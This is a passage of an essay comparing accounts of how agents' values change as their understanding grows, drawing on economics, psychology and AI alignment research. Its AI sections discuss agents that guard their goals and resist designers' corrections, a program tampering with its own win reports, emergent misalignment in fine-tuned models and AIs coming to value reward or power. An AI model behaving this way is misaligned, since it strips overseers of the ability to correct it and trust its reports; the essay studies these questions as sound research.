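Ngo pointed out that a forgotten shortcut, unlike a systematized value, could be much more complicated than the value it came from and apply to far fewer situations. An agent that started with "Alice and Bob should do well" might end up with "keep interest rates low unless prices are rising fast or the harvest has failed", which is longer and doesn't apply to a country without banks. Ruthenis answered that shortcuts found by translating upward would almost always be simpler, because higher levels are simpler. That seems right for "prosperity", but a policy for achieving prosperity can be as complicated as the economy requires. A complicated and narrow new goal is therefore evidence of caching, while a simple one is consistent with both caching and systematization.

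A better clue is how the new value is related to the old ones. A shortcut is usually something that causes what the agent wanted, or tends to go with it. A systematized value has the old values as special cases. Prosperity helps Alice to do well, but Alice's doing well isn't a kind of prosperity. It is a case of people doing well, so an agent that systematized would be more likely to end up wanting everyone to do well. Two offers would distinguish these goals:

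| Offer | Cares about Alice and Bob | Has cached "prosperity" | Has systematized to "everyone's welfare" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country prospers, but nobody is better off | Indifferent | Accepts | Indifferent |
| Strangers abroad gain a lot, and the country, Alice and Bob lose a little | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

The two accounts also differ on what causes the agent's values to change. On Ruthenis's account, the cause is how often the agent reasons at the higher level, while on Ngo's it is how often the agent meets cases that its values don't settle, and how much it likes simplicity. One could test this with two copies of an AI system. The first would plan for whole countries thousands of times, with Alice's and Bob's interests always clear. The second would plan much less often but face many hard cases, such as whether to help Alice at Bob's expense. The result would favor Ruthenis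 if only the first copy started to value prosperity for its own sake, and Ngo if only the second started to value everyone's welfare.

A reminder is a less reliable test. An agent that finds a note in its own records that reads "prosperity matters only because of Alice and Bob" may correct itself if it still cares about them. But if the old value is completely gone, the agent now wants prosperity for its own sake, which gives it no reason to return to the old value.

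Researchers have measured something close to Ruthenis's formula in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports experiments in which models chose between pairs of outcomes, and researchers used those choices to fit a utility to each outcome. They then compared a model's utility for a broad outcome, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, with the average of its utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by how likely each was. The gap was smaller in more capable models.

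This fits the formula but doesn't show at which level the models' values lie. A model whose utilities depended only on the party would give every Democratic candidate the same utility, so their average would automatically match its utility for a Democratic win. Telling the model who the nominee will be would help locate its values. If they are about the candidates and the model keeps its translation up to date, its utility for a Democratic win should move to the nominee's utility. If it has cached a value for the party, that utility should stay at the old average, even though the model rates the candidates differently.

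The researchers also built 20 small scenarios in which two starting states could each lead to either of two final states with different probabilities. Larger models' utilities for all four states more closely matched those of a planner who valued only the final states for their own sake. The match was poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so a close match isn't automatic. But an agent that had stored the right values for the starting states and forgotten why it valued them would match just as well, until the real probabilities changed.

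These tests assume that a model has stable preferences. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) checked this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 statements from the earlier research. They wrote a series of seven versions of each statement, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. For the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, this held in 41.3% of the series when the model answered directly and in 58.6% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%. The test is strict, since one slight dip makes a whole series fail. Still, a model that often fails it might accept the policy that ruins Alice in one conversation and reject it in the next without having cached or systematized anything.

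## What human value change shows

Ruthenis dropped friendship as an example because people are messy, but people are the only agents whose values anyone has been able to follow over whole lifetimes. If people often change how they care about the parts of a larger system when they learn about it, Ruthenis's conditions seldom hold for them. The survival argument describes people better than Ruthenis expected if they mostly keep caring about the same things and change only their beliefs.

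### Friends and politics

To argue that friendship changes, Ngo asked how many college students with strong political beliefs would say these haven't affected how they feel about friends who hold the opposite beliefs. Probably few would. But such students have usually joined a side as well as learned how politics works, and so have acquired aims that their friends can obstruct.

Ruthenis replied that other values are then at work. These needn't be about society. Someone with no political opinions still faces a conflict between two people she loves if she learns that her friend's job harms her sister.

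Suppose Anna and Ben have been friends since school. Anna studies politics, joins a party that Ben can't stand, and starts seeing him once a month instead of every week. If she now cares less about Ben himself, this is the kind of change Ngo described. If she cares about him as much as ever but now also cares about her party, everything that happened is consistent with Ruthenis's view.

Ngo could answer that people acquire the understanding and the loyalty together, which seems true of their own party. But a scholar who spends years studying the party politics of a distant country presumably doesn't end friendships over it, so understanding those politics may do little to change people's friendships if they don't belong to one of the parties.

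### Fixed tastes and changing prices

The Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) defended a bolder claim than Ruthenis's, that tastes stay the same over time and are the same for everybody. Their title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, is a Latin saying that there is no arguing about tastes. They took it to mean that tastes are as fixed as the Rocky Mountains, though people usually take it to mean that tastes are beyond the reach of reason. On their view, when someone's behavior changes, an economist should look for a change in prices, incomes, skills or information.

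They separated what people buy from what people ultimately want. A concertgoer buys tickets, but she ultimately wants the appreciation of music, which she produces from her time and her musical training. Listening adds to her training, so each later hour produces more appreciation.

Here is a simple version with invented numbers. A woman has ten free hours a week for music and walking. An hour of music gives her S units of appreciation, where S is her skill, and her utility is

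U = √(S · t) + √(10 − t)

where t is the hours she spends on music. As a beginner with S = 1, she does best by spending five hours on each. Years later, when S has reached 4, she does best with eight hours of music and two of walking. Her friends would say that she has come to love music, but U is the same function as before. Music has become cheaper, because an hour of it now gives her four times as much of what she wanted.

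Heroin works the other way in their account. Each dose reduces the euphoria a person gets from later doses, so euphoria becomes more expensive. If the person's demand for euphoria hardly responds to its cost, they take more heroin while getting less euphoria from it. The theory is partly testable. Stigler and Becker predicted that a tax would do little to reduce addicts' use of harmfully addictive goods, but would do much more to reduce their use of beneficially addictive ones like music.

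The same reasoning gives another explanation for why old people are often set in their ways. Ruthenis took this as a sign that people learn their values more slowly with age. On Stigler and Becker's account, an old person and a young one could have the same preferences, but the old person has less reason to change because they have skills suited to the old way of life and fewer years to benefit from new ones.

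Anna's case fits too. Before she studied politics, an evening with party members would have bored her because she couldn't follow the arguments. Now she can, so she gets more out of such evenings and spends fewer with Ben, though she is as fond of him as before.

Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof". They also said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. The lack of one is a difficulty for the claim that everyone has the same tastes.

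### Bradley's criticism

*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) compares three ways of modeling a person whose preferences change. Classical conditioning allows only the person's information to change. Jeffrey conditioning also allows changes in the person's initial beliefs, and generalized conditioning allows changes in fundamental desires as well. Classical conditioning is enough to model an agent that finds a pipe between the pump and its gear, but modeling an agent that starts to want the piston to move for its own sake requires generalized conditioning.

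Generalized conditioning covers every case that the narrower models cover, so the argument for fixed tastes has to be that they make explanations simpler. Bradley doubted that they do, because keeping tastes fixed may require assumptions about people's beliefs that are as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence. For example, the fixed-taste explanation of heroin use relies on a stock of "euphoric capital" that nobody has observed, while heroin certainly alters the brain. If preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if years of heroin use changed none of the fundamental ones.

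### Why choices often can't decide

Suppose an evening with Ben used to be worth 10 to Anna, and an evening with other friends 5. On the fixed-taste account, Ben's company is still worth 10, but arguments about politics now subtract 7, leaving 3. On the changed-taste account, his company is now worth only 3. She chooses the other friends on either account, because 3 is less than 5.

Inviting Anna to a concert with Ben would test whether her tastes have changed, since nobody can argue during a concert. If her tastes are fixed, the evening is worth 10 to her and she goes. If they have changed, it is worth 3 and she makes an excuse. But even if she makes an excuse, a defender of fixed tastes can still say that she doesn't want her party friends to see her with Ben, and that this lowers the evening's value by 7. An invitation that nobody else would hear about would test that explanation, but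 the defender could then offer another. Each test rules out one version of the fixed-tastes account, and the next version is usually a little harder to believe.

Some cases are hard to explain with the fixed-taste account. *A model of non-informational preference change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) describes a person who stops caring about poverty-related features of options while still knowing all the facts about them. In this model, each option is a point in a space with several dimensions, only some of which matter to the person. Preferences change when different dimensions start to matter.

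This suggests how the agent might change. At first it cares only about how fast the gear turns. Then it studies the machine, thinks about pistons all day, and begins to care about the piston's position. Nothing it learned about pistons justifies this, so Ruthenis can still ask why the agent would start to care. But learning can cause a change without justifying it. A letter reporting a death may make an outgoing person lose interest in parties, even though it contains no information about parties.

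People may also discover tastes they had all along, which is close to Ruthenis's view that an agent learns about its values by reflecting. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper on this idea, reports earlier findings that people predict their enjoyment fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate, but fail to predict changes in their tastes. These findings weaken the test proposed earlier, asking someone in advance whether they would treasure a pen with Lincoln's history. If a man says no and later puts such a pen in a glass case, he may have acquired a new value, or he may have had it all along and predicted his reaction badly.

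### When a means becomes an end

Ruthenis's explanation of how shortcuts become goals requires that people can come to want for its own sake something they once wanted only as a means. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adults normally acquire their motives this way. He held that each adult motive grows out of earlier ones and then stops depending on them, so any remaining bond is "historical, not functional".

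Allport's sailor first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a rich banker who doesn't need a sailor's wages, but he longs for the sea more than ever. Allport also describes a mother who doesn't want her child and looks after it because she fears the law and the neighbors. She comes to love it over the years, and it grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings. The neighbors now criticize her for indulging her child, but she doesn't give it up.

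The banker could still tell you why he first went to sea, and the mother may remember her resentment well. Allport made a similar point about neuroses. A man might trace his terror of travel to a locomotive that frightened him as a child, understand exactly why he was afraid then, and still be afraid. So "forgetting" may be the wrong word for what Ruthenis described. If Allport is right, an agent could remember exactly why it wanted prosperity and still come to want it for its own sake.

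The psychologist William McDougall had objected to an earlier version of this idea. If means turn into ends through practice, people should get more and more desperate to walk and button their shirts, since they practice these things every day. Allport answered by narrowing the claim so that only a skill a person is still perfecting supplies its own motive. A learner wants to drive for the sake of driving, but an experienced driver wants to get to work. Science, art and love can go on motivating people for life because nobody ever finishes perfecting them.

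For machines, this implies that someone who looks after a troublesome gear is more likely to grow attached to it than someone whose gear never needs attention. It also means that frequency of use alone doesn't predict whether a shortcut will become a goal, since people use their most perfected skills all the time.

Much of Allport's experimental evidence came from animals. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when they were full. Others kept taking a long path for a time after they had learned a short one. An irritant on their ears made rats scratch, and they still scratched unusually often a month later, when a microscope showed no irritation. These results show that behavior can outlast its original cause, but a rat that keeps taking the long path may have no desire about paths at all.

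More recent work in economics separates these possibilities. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) argue that changing people's behavior can change their motivation in three ways: they discover a preference, acquire a taste, or form a habit. A habit can alter motivation without necessarily changing preferences, so evidence of a habit doesn't show that a means has become an end. The banker is a better case if he makes plans to get back to sea that he never needed as a sailor, such as buying a boat, because habit alone wouldn't lead him to do that.

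Chapman and Gneezy also note that when incentives get people to go to the gym, the effect often disappears soon after the incentives stop. Allport, by contrast, had reported that industrial workers who were paid extra to speed up kept the faster pace after the extra pay ended. Later evidence therefore supports the claim that Allport's transformation can happen much better than his suggestion that motives ordinarily develop this way. It does little to show how often people's large-scale goals, such as a prosperous country, arise this way.

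### Flags, dogs and meat

Studies of moral opinion bear more directly on whether wider understanding changes people's concern for particular things. For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias told 360 people in Brazil and the United States stories about offensive acts that hurt nobody. The participants were adults and children of high and low social status. In one story, a woman cuts up an old flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. In another, a family eats its dog after a car kills it.

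Students at elite universities tended to treat the acts as breaches of convention or matters of personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, treated them as moral violations. Among these participants, how the stories made them feel predicted their judgments better than whether they thought the acts did any harm.

If education caused the difference, the study would favor Ngo's view, because a student who adopts the general principle that only harm is wrong no longer has a reason for a separate rule about flags. But the researchers compared different people at one time, so they didn't observe anyone's values changing, and elite students also differ from other people in wealth and upbringing. The study also measured moral judgments and feelings, which are not the same as terminal values. For example, a student can believe that eating a dead dog is a private matter and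 still refuse to eat her own dog, however much she was paid.

Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradley Cokelet and Peter Singer also measured behavior in a 2020 study of ethics teaching. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them.

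| | Studied meat | Studied charity |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases with meat, before | 52% | 52% |
| Purchases with meat, after | 45% | 52% |
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |

Among students who studied meat, meat purchases of at least $4.99 fell by about an eighth. The other students' purchases didn't change, so the teaching is a plausible cause, though the researchers couldn't tell which part of it had the effect.

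The receipts measure behavior, and the questionnaire measures moral beliefs. Ruthenis could say that the students had always disliked cruelty to animals and had now learned how much of it goes into producing a hamburger. Stigler and Becker could describe the same change as a rise in the effective price of a hamburger, since eating one now brought an unpleasant thought. Ngo could say that the students' separate feelings about pets and wildlife had begun to merge into a general concern for animals. All three accounts predict that the students would buy fewer hamburgers. They would differ about a student who already knew every fact in the reading and changed only after encountering the argument, but the receipts don't identify such students.

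### Values made out of understanding

All these attempts to decide between changed beliefs and changed values assume that people keep the two apart. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) begins with a robot that does keep them apart. It collects spare change around its owner's house, and its utility function is defined over ordinary objects such as coins. When a prankster upgrades its world-model to particle physics, the utility function's input no longer contains coins, and the robot crashes. Wei Dai thought that people face such crises too, because much of what they value isn't among the basic things that physics describes. Yet people who study physics still pick up coins and visit their friends. One explanation is that people don't have a separate utility function that a new theory could break.

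*Ah Motiva 2* (2025), by the AI alignment writer Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, develops a similar view, that many parts of the mind make up a single human value. A friendship includes the tendency to notice the friend in a crowded street, the memory of what the two of you do together, and skills that work best when the friend is there. Each of these can revive the others after a long separation. If someone deleted all your knowledge about the friend, you might still feel a moment of warmth when you met them, but it would have nothing to attach to and might soon fade.

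The same is true of a simpler want, such as liking blueberries. To like blueberries, a person has to know what they are, and people learn this by seeing, picking and eating them. So the parts of the brain that guide the hand and recognize the fruit are part of what makes the person value blueberries.

This would undermine the survival argument's idea that a function u stays fixed while the world-model around it grows. If what Anna knows about Ben partly constitutes her love for him, then learning what his job does to other people changes part of what that love consists of, but it doesn't follow that she loves him less. Ruthenis might welcome another point in *Ah Motiva 2*, that an abstract idea leaves the concrete things beneath it in place. For example, Maxwell's equations describe electricity and magnetism in general, but they didn't erase Faraday's experiments.

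Another of its examples shows how a new value can arise without replacing anything. A woman who has always used her voice for speaking concludes that God gave it to her for singing. She found this purpose by thinking about the whole she believes her voice belongs to. She now values singing but still talks as much as before. An agent might likewise decide that its gear is "for" the piston and start to care about the piston too, while still wanting one turn a minute. The old goal would survive but would compete with the new one for the agent's time.

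Benson-Tilsen makes the firm claim only about current human values, and answers "Maybe!" to the question of whether a more cleanly designed mind would keep its values separate from its abilities.

### Systematizing or suppressing

A commenter on Ngo's post doubted that utilitarians, Ngo's clearest example, had replaced many values with a simple one. Many self-described hardcore utilitarians seemed to the commenter to have a somewhat confused verbal part of the mind that conflicts with the other parts and sometimes suppresses them. The commenter also thought that the mind constantly builds goals at many levels without any special process of systematization. A person who feels cold, for example, learns the general goal of staying warm, and from that the narrower goal of owning a coat.

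Ngo replied that some people systematize far more than others of similar intelligence, and that an account in which everyone systematizes constantly doesn't explain why. That is a fair point, but suppression could also explain some of the difference, since people may vary in how strongly they suppress feelings that don't fit their theory.

Suppose a man says that he now values everyone's welfare equally and no longer gives his sister any special weight. If he has really replaced his old value, a call from the hospital about her should move him no more than a call about a stranger in the same condition, apart from his being better placed to help her. He will probably leave for the hospital before considering what his theory recommends if he has only suppressed the old value. Ruthenis could then say that his love for his sister had survived the theory, though for years it had not affected where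 he gave money.

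## What follows for the goals of AI systems

The man whose sister is in the hospital can't delete his love for her, but an AI system might be able to edit the program that contains its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all advanced systems would instead protect their utility functions from modification. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this tendency goal-content integrity. Such a system would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has, which is also why the agent with three gears refused to switch to the shaft. This reasoning doesn't apply to subgoals, which a sensible agent revises whenever it learns something relevant.

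Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it enough to make good deals with it. Other agents may care what it wants and reward it for changing. It may want to become a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. It may also drop part of its utility function to free the resources used to store it. Suppose our agent's goal includes a clause about belts. Storing the clause uses resources worth 0.001 a year, and there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that the clause will make a difference worth 100. The clause is then worth only 0.0001 a year, so the agent deletes it. If the agent had thought belts were common until it studied the machine, learning about the whole would have led it to delete part of its goal, and the deletion would have served the goal it started with.

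In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the general claim by imagining an agent with randomly chosen desires. Decision theory does give such an agent a bias toward preserving its desires, but only in the sense that the odds are better than even. Gallow also describes an agent that serves its goal best by letting the goal change. It wants only to push a left-hand button as often as possible, but pushing it makes the agent want only to push the right-hand button, and pushing that one reverses the change.

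### When an agent that can rewrite itself keeps its goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what the argument requires. In their model, with each action the agent does something in the world and chooses the utility function it will use at the next step. The agent discounts future utility by a factor γ per step.

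In the pump example, daily oiling raises the chance that the gear turns properly from 0.45 to 0.95. The example shows how the three kinds of agent differ. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a steady utility of c per day is worth c / (1 − 0.9), or 10c. The agent can keep its utility function u or install u′, which assigns 1 to every possible outcome. An agent with u′ has no reason to oil the pump, so suppose it stops.

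| Kind of agent | How it judges the change | Keep u | Install u′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have afterward | 9.5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By u, assuming its behavior won't change | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Realistic | By u, predicting its new behavior correctly | 9.5 | 4.5 |

The hedonistic agent installs u′. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might install u′ by accident. The realistic agent refuses, and Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that a realistic agent's choices will remain the best ones by its original utility function, whatever rule for choosing actions it switches to. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal agent does not modify itself, whereas this result covers every optimal realistic agent.

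Goal-content integrity requires an agent that foresees what a modification will do and judges the result by its present goals. The proof also assumes that the agent already knows the effects of every modification, which is a demanding assumption for a real system. Keeping its goals doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the evidence of whether it has met them. For example, a chess program that keeps its goal of winning might still alter the software that reports who won.

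A more important assumption of the theorem here is that utility depends on the history of the agent's actions and inputs. A new theory of physics never produces a history that the utility function doesn't cover, so premise 3 holds automatically. If the function is supposed to be about a gear, someone must already have settled how every possible sequence of gauge readings and camera images bears on the gear. The theorem therefore shows that an agent will protect a complete goal, but it doesn't apply to an agent whose goal has gaps.

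### Keeping a goal and deciding what it means

Suppose a realistic agent wants its gear to turn once a minute and then learns that gears can slip on their shafts. It would refuse any modification that made it care less about turning. But u doesn't determine whether a slipping gear gets a 1 or a 0, so the agent's reason for refusing such modifications can't help it choose between the two values.

Once the agent has chosen, the same reasoning gives it a reason to keep that choice. Two copies of the agent might fill the gap in opposite ways for no deep reason, and each would then resist being changed to match the other. An engineer who wanted slippage to count as failure would have to specify that before the agent chose. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers' corrections in general, and that if the designers meant its utility function to improve as it learned,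 it would want to switch the learning off.

Omohundro expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, and thought this would lead them to protect those functions. If so, a goal is most likely to turn into something its designers didn't expect while the system is clarifying it. Bostrom thought that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. An AI that was similarly unsure of its goal would have reason both to keep it and to stay open to correction about what it is, and might not be able to do both.

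### Tegmark's argument from physics

Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that an agent could always keep its goals as its understanding improved. Whatever its goal, an AI has a reason to improve its model of the world, and in doing so it may discover that the goal was misguided or undefined. In his example, programmers tell an AI to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to a goal like maximizing the meaningfulness of human life.

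He concluded that only goals about physical quantities, such as energy or the arrangement of particles, are sure to stay well defined. In his view, a truly well-defined final goal would specify how every particle in the universe should end up. Most possible arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, and nobody knows how good they are. He found no goal of this kind that was both definable and desirable.

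The best reply is that a goal needs to cover only the situations the agent thinks could arise, and it can do this without mentioning particles. The goal "the gear turns once a minute" covers a vast number of arrangements of atoms. If "gear" and "turn" are natural latents, later models that make the same predictions will still determine them. Souls are more like phlogiston, but many concepts that an AI might have goals about are not. Physical quantities are also less safe than Tegmark suggests, since relativity split one of them, mass, into two. His guarantee would hold only for the terms of a finished physics, which nobody has yet. But the reply is much weaker for goals about meaning or dignity than for goals about gears, and goals about meaning or dignity are among those that people would most like AI systems to have.

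Tegmark also compared an AI's programmed goal to our genes' "goal" of copying themselves. People who understand evolution still use contraceptives, and he suggested that an AI that understands itself might find its programmed goal just as banal. But he explained contraception by saying that people are loyal only to their emotional preferences, and learning about evolution didn't change those preferences. A couple who use contraceptives haven't given up a goal they used to have. The comparison is a good warning that training may give an AI different goals from the ones its designers intended, but it doesn't show that an agent's own goals change when the agent learns where they came from.

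### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Bostrom's paper also contains the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, argues against a stronger version, which holds that building an intelligent agent to pursue a given goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. She also rejects the opposite idea, that all goals converge as intelligence increases, though she thinks agents' values tend to change as they become more intelligent.

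One of her arguments is that intelligence and goals should be correlated, because more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, and the most natural way to write a utility function is in terms of some ontology. Paperclips, for example, are a natural thing to care about for a mind roughly as clever as a human's, but they may be an awkward category for a much more capable one.

To rescue an old goal, the agent needs a map from the new ontology to the old one, and Taylor thinks such maps usually involve "warps". Suppose you believe a house has certain rooms connected in a certain way, but it actually has more rooms, connected differently. You can stretch the old floor plan over the new one, but it won't fit exactly. In the comments, she considers measuring the warping and choosing the map with the least, which is roughly what de Blanc's method does. But she asks why anyone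 should trust the measure, since choosing one seems to her more like a preference than a rule of rationality.

Taylor says that, ideally, a new ontology would agree with the old one and only add detail. The gear example is such a case, since the map takes each pair (x, y) to x and no adjustment is needed. So her argument doesn't refute Ruthenis's conditional claim, though if she is right, its conditions will rarely hold for an agent that becomes much more intelligent. Intelligence and goals could also be correlated without any agent changing its goals, if designers gave more intelligent agents different goals from the start.

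Wei Dai objected that it is very weak evidence against a satisfactory general method that nobody has found one so far. Taylor agrees that finding one would change her mind about this argument. She guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, where 90 would mean they are completely independent, while a commenter suggested 60. Taylor admits it's unclear what question she is answering with her guess.

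Another of her arguments implies that an AI's choices may not reveal whether its beliefs or its values have changed. Suppose one agent thinks there is a one-half chance that the piston is connected to its gear, and cares about the gear equally either way. A second agent thinks the chance is two-thirds but cares half as much about the gear when the piston is connected. If neither can affect the connection, every action's expected utility for the second agent is two-thirds of what it is for the first, so they always make the same choices. Yet the first agent satisfies premise 1 and the second violates it. To find out whether an AI's values have changed, an experimenter therefore also needs to know its beliefs, or must offer it choices in which they make no difference.

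### Goals that a system learns in training

Everitt's realistic agent can inspect its utility function and refuse to replace it, but a large language model has no such function written into it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs, and these weights encode both its knowledge and any values it has. In *Value systematization*, Ngo expects an AI's values to be entangled with the concepts in its world-model.

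This gives a goal another way to change. Suppose a model has learned to value being honest with "the user", and further training on ordinary text refines its concept of a user to include other AI systems. It may now be honest with them too. The model never considered whether to change its goal, so it never had the chance to refuse. Goal-content integrity works through an agent's decisions, and a model in training normally doesn't decide how its weights change. (Ngo mentions a possible exception, in which a model deliberately reasons about what its values should be so that training will build its conclusions into the weights.)

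Some features of training might keep values stable anyway. Each step changes the weights only slightly. The early layers of a network can also be harder to change than the later ones, because the training signal may fade on its way back to them. Values stored in those layers might therefore last. But Ngo warns against judging stability by how much the weights have changed. A change could leave nearly all of a model's goals in place and still turn a terminal goal into an instrumental one.

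A written utility function and a learned goal therefore tend to fail in different ways. The written function can fail because the new model no longer contains the objects the function refers to, as happened to the agent that treated carbon atoms as basic objects. A learned goal will probably keep producing answers, because it uses whatever concepts the model has now, but those answers may change without anyone noticing.

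### Ngo's sketch of an AI's early values

Ngo expects AI systems with general intelligence to first pick up a mixture of values that earned reward in training. Users would approve of some, such as honesty and obedience, and of others only in some contexts, such as curiosity or gaining access to more tools. Training might also mistakenly reward values that people disapprove of, such as appearing trustworthy without deserving it. Ngo thinks behavior would be broadly acceptable at this stage, because extreme misbehavior would conflict with many of these values at once.

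Systematization could go well or badly. An AI that valued human morality and coordination with other AIs might come to value benevolence toward other agents. One that valued curiosity, tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world. A commenter found the second change less plausible than the usual account, in which an AI seeks power only as a means. Ngo replied that an AI's terminal goals are probably related to what it was rewarded for in training, which likely includes things like resources and tools.

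An AI can have goals about parts of a larger system, much like the goal about the gear. It might value giving this user an honest answer, and later learn how its conversations fit into a company, a market and a training process. Ngo thinks it might systematize its values only when it meets a new situation like this, as a politician may not think seriously about what to do with power until after winning an election. At first the AI might behave the same way, but it would now be honest for the sake of something else.

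An AI could also come to value reward itself once it understood that it was in training. Ngo pointed out that this value is badly defined after training stops, because nobody is giving out rewards. The researcher Paul Christiano suggested that an AI could care about reward only in episodes that developers later use for training. Ngo thought this idea also left too many cases unclear, and that an AI would tend to move toward values that apply whether or not it is in training. Premise 3 fails here too, with the AI's training as the larger machine.

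Still, Ngo expects early AI systems to be more conservative about their values than people are. Human brains face much tighter limits on size and data than artificial networks do, so people need simple ideas more. An AI could match human abilities while keeping a larger and messier set of values. Developers may also build in conservatism, since a system whose core values often shifted would be unreliable. Even an AI only as conservative as a person would hesitate to adopt a goal that looked alien to it, such as filling the world with tiny molecular shapes, however simple that goal was.

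However, training already favors simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency because it helps models apply what they learn to new tasks. One commenter also doubted that an account of values under training would still apply once an AI could modify itself, because the AI might then change in idiosyncratic ways without the guardrails people have. Ngo calls the idea of value systematization very speculative.

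### What experiments have found

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model a selection of open-ended questions unrelated to code. It expressed misaligned views, such as that AI should enslave humans, in about 20% of its answers, while the original GPT-4o never did.

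In one of their controls, users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model was trained to write the same kind of code but showed almost none of the broader change, so learning about security flaws was not enough to cause it. The change seems to have come from training the model to secretly give users something harmful. This supports Ruthenis's view that knowledge alone does little, but the spread from code to other behavior also looks like Ngo's move from a narrow value to a broader one.

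Follow-up work in 2025 found the same effect with other kinds of training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports, and found misalignment rates of up to 40%. Researchers at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred examples of good behavior was enough to realign a misaligned model, so if these models had acquired new goals, the goals weren't deeply fixed.

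Goals can also drift when the weights don't change. Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave models a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to pressure from competing objectives over a long task. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the earlier text, which suggests something more like habit than a considered change of values. The goals were instructions from someone else, so these models may never have held them as terminal values.

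Mazeika and colleagues found in *Utility Engineering* that more capable models had more coherent preferences. These models know more, but they have usually also been trained differently in how to behave, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Ajayi and colleagues found that even GPT-5.4 often prefers a worse version of an outcome, so current models may not have goals stable enough for us to ask whether those goals would survive new knowledge.

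None of these studies tests what happens when a model's understanding grows without further training on its values. Betley's control comes closest, but its models learned to write code rather than learning how a part they valued fits into a larger system.

### An experiment that would separate the two

Researchers could run the gear example on a language model. They would invent a machine, so that the model couldn't know about it from earlier training, and call one of its wheels K. First they would train the model on thousands of choices in which it gives up other things to keep K turning once a minute, without mentioning the rest of the machine. They would then test it with new wordings and new trade-offs to see whether it had learned more than a verbal habit, and make four copies of the trained model.

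| Copy | What it gets next | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| A | Training on factual statements about how the whole machine works, including that K drives a piston | A larger world-model |
| B | The same amount of training on an unrelated invented machine | The effect of further training as such |
| C | The same statements as A, but in its instructions, with its weights fixed | Knowledge without further training |
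| D | Training on choices that favor the piston over K | Direct training on values |

The statements for A and C would have to avoid words like "purpose" and "vital", because text that praises the piston could teach a model to value it. The piston also shouldn't do anything people need. If it pumped water to a town, the model's concern for the town would conflict with its goal about K, so a change in its choices wouldn't be evidence against Ruthenis. A quiz would check that A and C had both learned how the machine works.

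Each copy would then choose many times between two certain outcomes. In one, K turns once a minute while the piston stands idle, and in the other, the piston runs while K stands still. Because the outcomes are certain, the copies' beliefs about what causes what should not affect their choices. This avoids the problem of the two agents that made the same choices despite having different beliefs and values.

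Suppose all four copies chose K 90% of the time before they were treated differently, and that afterward B chooses it 85% of the time and A 70%. Further training itself would then account for 5 points of A's fall, and learning about the machine for the other 15. If C also fell to about 75%, understanding the machine would be enough to shift the model's choices. If C stayed at 90%, the more likely cause of those 15 points would be the way training stores new facts among the model's values. If Ruthenis's claim is right, A and B should not differ, and C should not fall. D should fall sharply, and if it didn't, the test probably couldn't detect a changed value in the other copies either.

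A second version would test Ngo's claim about incomplete ontologies. The new statements would reveal that K is two wheels that can separate, a possibility the original training never covered. If Ngo is right, A would move further toward the piston than in the first version, because "whatever drives the piston" would now be better defined than "K". Researchers would need to repeat both versions with several separately trained models, since models with the same training can differ by chance in how they handle cases it didn't cover.
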